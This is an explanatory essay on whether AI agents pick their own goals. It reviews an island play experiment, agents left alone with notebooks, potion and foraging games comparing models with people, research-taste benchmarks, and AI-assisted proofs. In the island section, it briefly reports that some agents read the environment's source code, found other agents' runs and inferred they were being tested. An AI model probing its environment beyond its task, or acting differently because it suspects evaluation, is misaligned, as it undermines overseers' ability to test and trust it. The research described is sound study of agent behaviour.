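The thirteen agents began in identical conditions but spent their time very differently. Agent 9 used most of its fourth hour to spell its name, Eko, in cubes. When it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it laid out a heart as a memorial. It later used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. In the second half of its stay, it made a new pattern every hour, including several constellations. Agent 1 set eight cubes around a structure it called a cathedral, then tried to hop all the way round on the cubes without touching the ground.

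Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Agent 12 never climbed anything. In each of 25 consecutive hours, it read a list of the figures it had already made, thought of one that wasn't on it, and laid it out on the ground. Its figures included an anchor, a butterfly and an hourglass.

Cloos and colleagues argue that, judged by behaviour alone, the agents were playing. The agents made up rules they didn't need, returned to old activities in new forms, pretended objects were something else, and weren't strongly committed to their goals. They also knew the island would reset within the hour, so they can't have been building things to keep. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

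### How free the choice was

Each agent had a file describing it as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. An agent that explored after reading this may only have been following that guidance.

The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that the description of a curious character wasn't the main cause. But the agents still had a knowledge file, with advice to label entries as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which comes close to asking for experiments. And whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message still asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

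That message was important because the agents often ended their turn as if they had finished. Without the hourly resets, they also became less active after a few hours and tended to fall into idle loops. Presgraves's test of self-direction removes every prompt and schedule. These agents would probably fail it because, although they chose what to do, they relied on outside messages and resets to keep going. They could still decline to continue when prompted. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge of it and answered the next few messages with a single full stop.

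The choice of model also mattered. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the same description of a curious character but did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and the group spent more of its time resting or editing files. So telling a model it is curious isn't enough to make it act that way. The difference must come from how the companies trained the models or from the software that runs them.

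The Claude agents found out things about this particular island that no text could have told them. Human culture and writing may well explain their choice of activities, though. Bowling, basketball and constellations all come from human culture, and human writing is full of people who amuse themselves on islands, so a sceptic could say that the agents were playing the part of a castaway with time to spare.

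In early runs, some agents took an interest in the experiment itself, which the researchers hadn't intended. They read the island's source code or came across other agents' runs. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The researchers then sealed each agent off from everything except its own island.

### What the agents learned, and what they got wrong

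After the thirty hours, the researchers gave the agents four tasks they hadn't known about, with an hour for each. Thirteen new agents, identical except that their memory files contained only the initial instructions, got the same tasks.

The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, against 3.5 for the newcomers. Another task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. Twelve cubes are enough for only two, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, and one built 16. Only two newcomers built more than two, and the best built 6. More than half of the newcomers failed to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground, compared with three of the experienced agents. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

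The models' weights never changed, so the improvement must have come from the files. To check this, the researchers deleted one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' files and compared the edited agents with unedited copies:

- Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. The number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, and its other scores stayed the same.
- Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing while jumping, which sends a cube much higher. It then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire. But it got *more* objects up there in the hour, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.
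- Agent 7 lost a false belief, that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. It then built taller towers.

The researchers hadn't known that throwing while jumping would work. GPT-5.5 had written part of the simulator and added the effect without being asked. So at least some of what the agents knew came from their own investigations, and their notes were useful in the way we expect knowledge to be. The experiment doesn't show that play is a particularly good way to learn, because the newcomers used for comparison had spent no time on the island. Thirty hours of assigned practice might have taught the agents more.

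Agent 12's files help explain why it never climbed. It had recorded as "verified" that jumping raised it by only about two centimetres, and had added advice not to waste time trying to climb. Other agents climbed easily by jumping and walking at the same time. So agent 12's long series of pictures may have reflected either a liking for pictures or a mistaken belief that there wasn't much else to do. In McCarthy's sense it *could* climb, but it didn't know that, so it never really chose not to. The advice also made the mistake hard to correct, because an agent that followed it would never collect evidence that climbing was possible.

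Agent 10 did better. It wrote a program to juggle two cubes, recorded ten perfect rounds in its memory, and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried fifty rounds, and the program reported that all fifty had succeeded in 2.4 seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to check, but it noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing most of the cubes again just after letting go of them. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

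The agents were less careful about explanations. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared throws that weren't alike. Cloos and colleagues think the agents are good at finding regularities but less reliable at separating what their evidence shows from the mechanisms they propose to explain it.

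### Agents with only a notebook or a few files

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), agents could only store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who gave brief answers. Szeider told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also described them as designed for "continuous exploration". Each of the six models had three runs of ten rounds.

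In seven of the 18 runs, including all those with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In another seven, including all those with Claude Opus 4.1, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. In the other four, it experimented on itself.

One o3 agent came close to the imaginary program that starts studying ants without being told to. It began with how ants lay scent trails, then thought of adding "negative pheromones" to mark paths to avoid. It turned this into an algorithm, worked out equations for a simple case, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the steps in its reasoning and found four bugs. Nobody had mentioned ants, but computer scientists have written a great deal about algorithms based on ant trails, so the subject is not a very surprising choice for a language model. Szeider thinks the three patterns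 probably reflect the models' training data and design, not real self-awareness.

The agents' experiments on themselves were less impressive. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next round by sending the operator a message, but began by reading its notes. It decided that this was still consistent with its nature, and for its next experiment predicted only that it would start with some kind of internal reflection. The vaguer prediction was harder to get wrong, so the agent probably learned little about itself.

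Many of these agents wrote about themselves, which isn't surprising because they had little else to examine, and a person alone in a room with a notebook might do the same.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, access to a folder of files and told it to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which are standard exercises for beginners. It didn't look through its files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same one in the next run.

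This is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026, but it shows how much an agent's apparent interests can depend on its records. The small model repeated itself less when the researchers encouraged it to record each task along with its actions and their results. Agent 12 on the island similarly avoided repeating its figures by checking a list.

### Choosing which potion to learn

Unlike these experiments, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people, using a simple game. Players try to brew six potions, each with a secret recipe. An easy potion takes two ingredients in the right order and a hard one takes four. With four ingredients to choose from, an easy potion has 12 possible recipes and a hard one has 24. After some practice, players make 144 attempts, choosing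 which potion to try before each one. They then take a surprise test on all the recipes.

The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. One of the models, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments so that it would predict human behaviour. To measure how varied a player's choices were, they calculated

variety = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*₆ ln *p*₆),

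where *p*₁ is the share of attempts that went to the first potion, and so on. Someone who divides their attempts equally among the six potions scores ln 6, or about 1.79, and someone who always picks the same one scores 0. Choosing one potion 141 times and another 3 times gives a score of 0.10. These are the averages:

| | Same potion as last time | Easy potion | Variety | Success while choosing | Success in the test |
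|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 61% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 88% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 62% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 63% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and then made that potion repeatedly. This gave it a very high success rate before the test, but knowing one recipe out of six earns a test score of about 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, usually without ever making it. In every run, that potion was the first on the list.

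People spread their attempts widely, although they received no extra pay for learning the recipes. Most moved on to another potion after mastering one, as a player who cared about learning progress would, whereas GPT-5 behaved as if filling the flask were the only goal.

Repeating one potion isn't clearly a mistake. The prompt asked which potion the model would like to create and didn't tell it to learn all six. A student in a psychology experiment may assume she is supposed to learn the game. Molinaro and colleagues partly tested this by telling GPT-5 it was a student in a study for course credit, but it still chose the same potion 95% of the time. Asking it to reason first raised the figure to 98%. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words made little difference to most models. When the newer GPT-5.4 played on a website like the one people had used, it repeated itself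 84% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It tried hard potions about as often as they did and learned nearly every recipe, but its test scores were almost the same in every run, while people's varied widely. The game also offers players only six goals, so it can't show whether a model would have thought of a better one.

The potion game's results look very different from those on the island, where agents constantly tried new things. The two experiments used different models, but that can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5 made one potion again and again in the game but invented long projects in Szeider's experiment. In the game, it chose from a menu and the researchers had set it to reason as little as possible, while in Szeider's experiment it had a notebook and an invitation to explore. It is therefore unwise to call a model curious or unadventurous without describing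 the situation.

### Proposing and judging research projects

A potion takes a few seconds to make, but a research project can take years. To choose one, a biologist has to think of a question, judge it more worthwhile than the others she could ask, commit her time to it, and abandon it if it leads nowhere. A machine might do any one of these things without the others.

Language models can easily propose projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals included the fields' tasks and methods, but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to use.

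A low score on this test could mean that a model had better ideas than everyone else. To check this, experts rated the proposals and the published papers without knowing which was which. The proposals trailed the papers most on how likely they seemed to succeed, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. It is therefore unlikely that most of the unusual proposals were good ideas that people had missed. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because each human project had already worked well enough to be published.

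The ability to judge whether a proposal is worthwhile is harder to test, because experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched another's an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards, the estimate was 68% for preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence.

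For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%. When Sarah Wang tested newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it, although models had improved greatly at many other tasks.

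With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so most of the differences between models mean little. The best model chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. On those 18, models seem to give too much weight to which proposal answers the question more directly, and too little to which would make the better project. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

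Other tests also have problems. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster, and they did badly, but its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's quality. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra and colleagues asked models and people, including members of the public and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors, how interesting they found various mathematics problems. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most failed to reproduce the spread of human opinions, and their reasons matched people's only weakly.

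All these tests measure whether models share human taste, not whether they have their own. A model with unusual but consistent interests would do badly on them. But consistency wouldn't be enough for good judgment, since a model could consistently prefer proposals with longer titles. To show that a model's taste was both its own and good, we would need to let it pursue the projects it preferred and evaluate the results.

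### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, goes some way towards this. It uses language models to generate an idea for a machine learning experiment, rate how interesting, new and practical the idea is, and search for earlier work on it. It then writes the code, runs the experiment, writes a paper and reviews it. With the organisers' agreement, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a machine learning conference workshop on disappointing results. One, which reported that a method for helping networks generalise hadn't worked, scored high enough for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it, as planned.

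People gave the system its broad topic and picked which three papers to submit. Within that topic, the system proposed a project and carried it out, but it couldn't have switched to another topic or decided not to do research. It kept working toward a finished paper because the program around the model required it, much as the island agents kept going because they were sent a message instructing them to.

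The system tried several versions of an experiment, dropped those that failed and built on those that looked promising. It was only changing subgoals, which is a different skill from abandoning the whole project because something else has become more worthwhile.

### Knowing when to give up

Molinaro and colleagues tested that skill with another game. Players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind to a net. On each turn they can add more of the kind they are collecting, or switch to another kind and lose what is in the net. The number of each animal on offer changes over time.

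Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already has 30 crabs in it. If the game now offers 5 crabs or 20 fish a turn, filling the net with crabs will take 14 more turns, while starting over with fish will take only 5. The player should switch, even though it means throwing away 30 crabs. People often keep going too long in situations like this because they don't want to waste what they have already done.

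The researchers estimated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0. The average score was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.7 for Qwen3 and 4.6 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 switched less readily than people did. Centaur scored −1.7, so it switched too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate a score for it.

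Gemini's resemblance to people may be less meaningful than it looks, because the human data were public and the model could have seen them in training. Resembling people also isn't an advantage here, since a better player would abandon goals sooner than most people do. The extreme cases are more informative. An agent that sticks to its first goal doesn't show much commitment if it never weighs that goal against the alternatives, and an agent that keeps switching can hardly have a project.

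### Who chose the mathematics problems of 2026

The most celebrated AI results of 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had long valued. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

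The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven prize problems in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

It is less clear who chose the method. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method and the agents carried it out, but on OpenAI's account the agents may have found it themselves, though staff could also have suggested it. Either way, the agents didn't have to recognise that the problem was worth solving, because it already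 carried a million-dollar prize.

These proofs do count against one reading of the poor results on *TASTE*, that models can't tell a promising direction from a hopeless one. Proving a theorem this difficult requires choosing among many possible intermediate results and abandoning most of them, and the models must have made many of those choices. They had an advantage that safety researchers lack, because a computer can check whether each step of a proof is correct, though not whether the theorem is worth proving.
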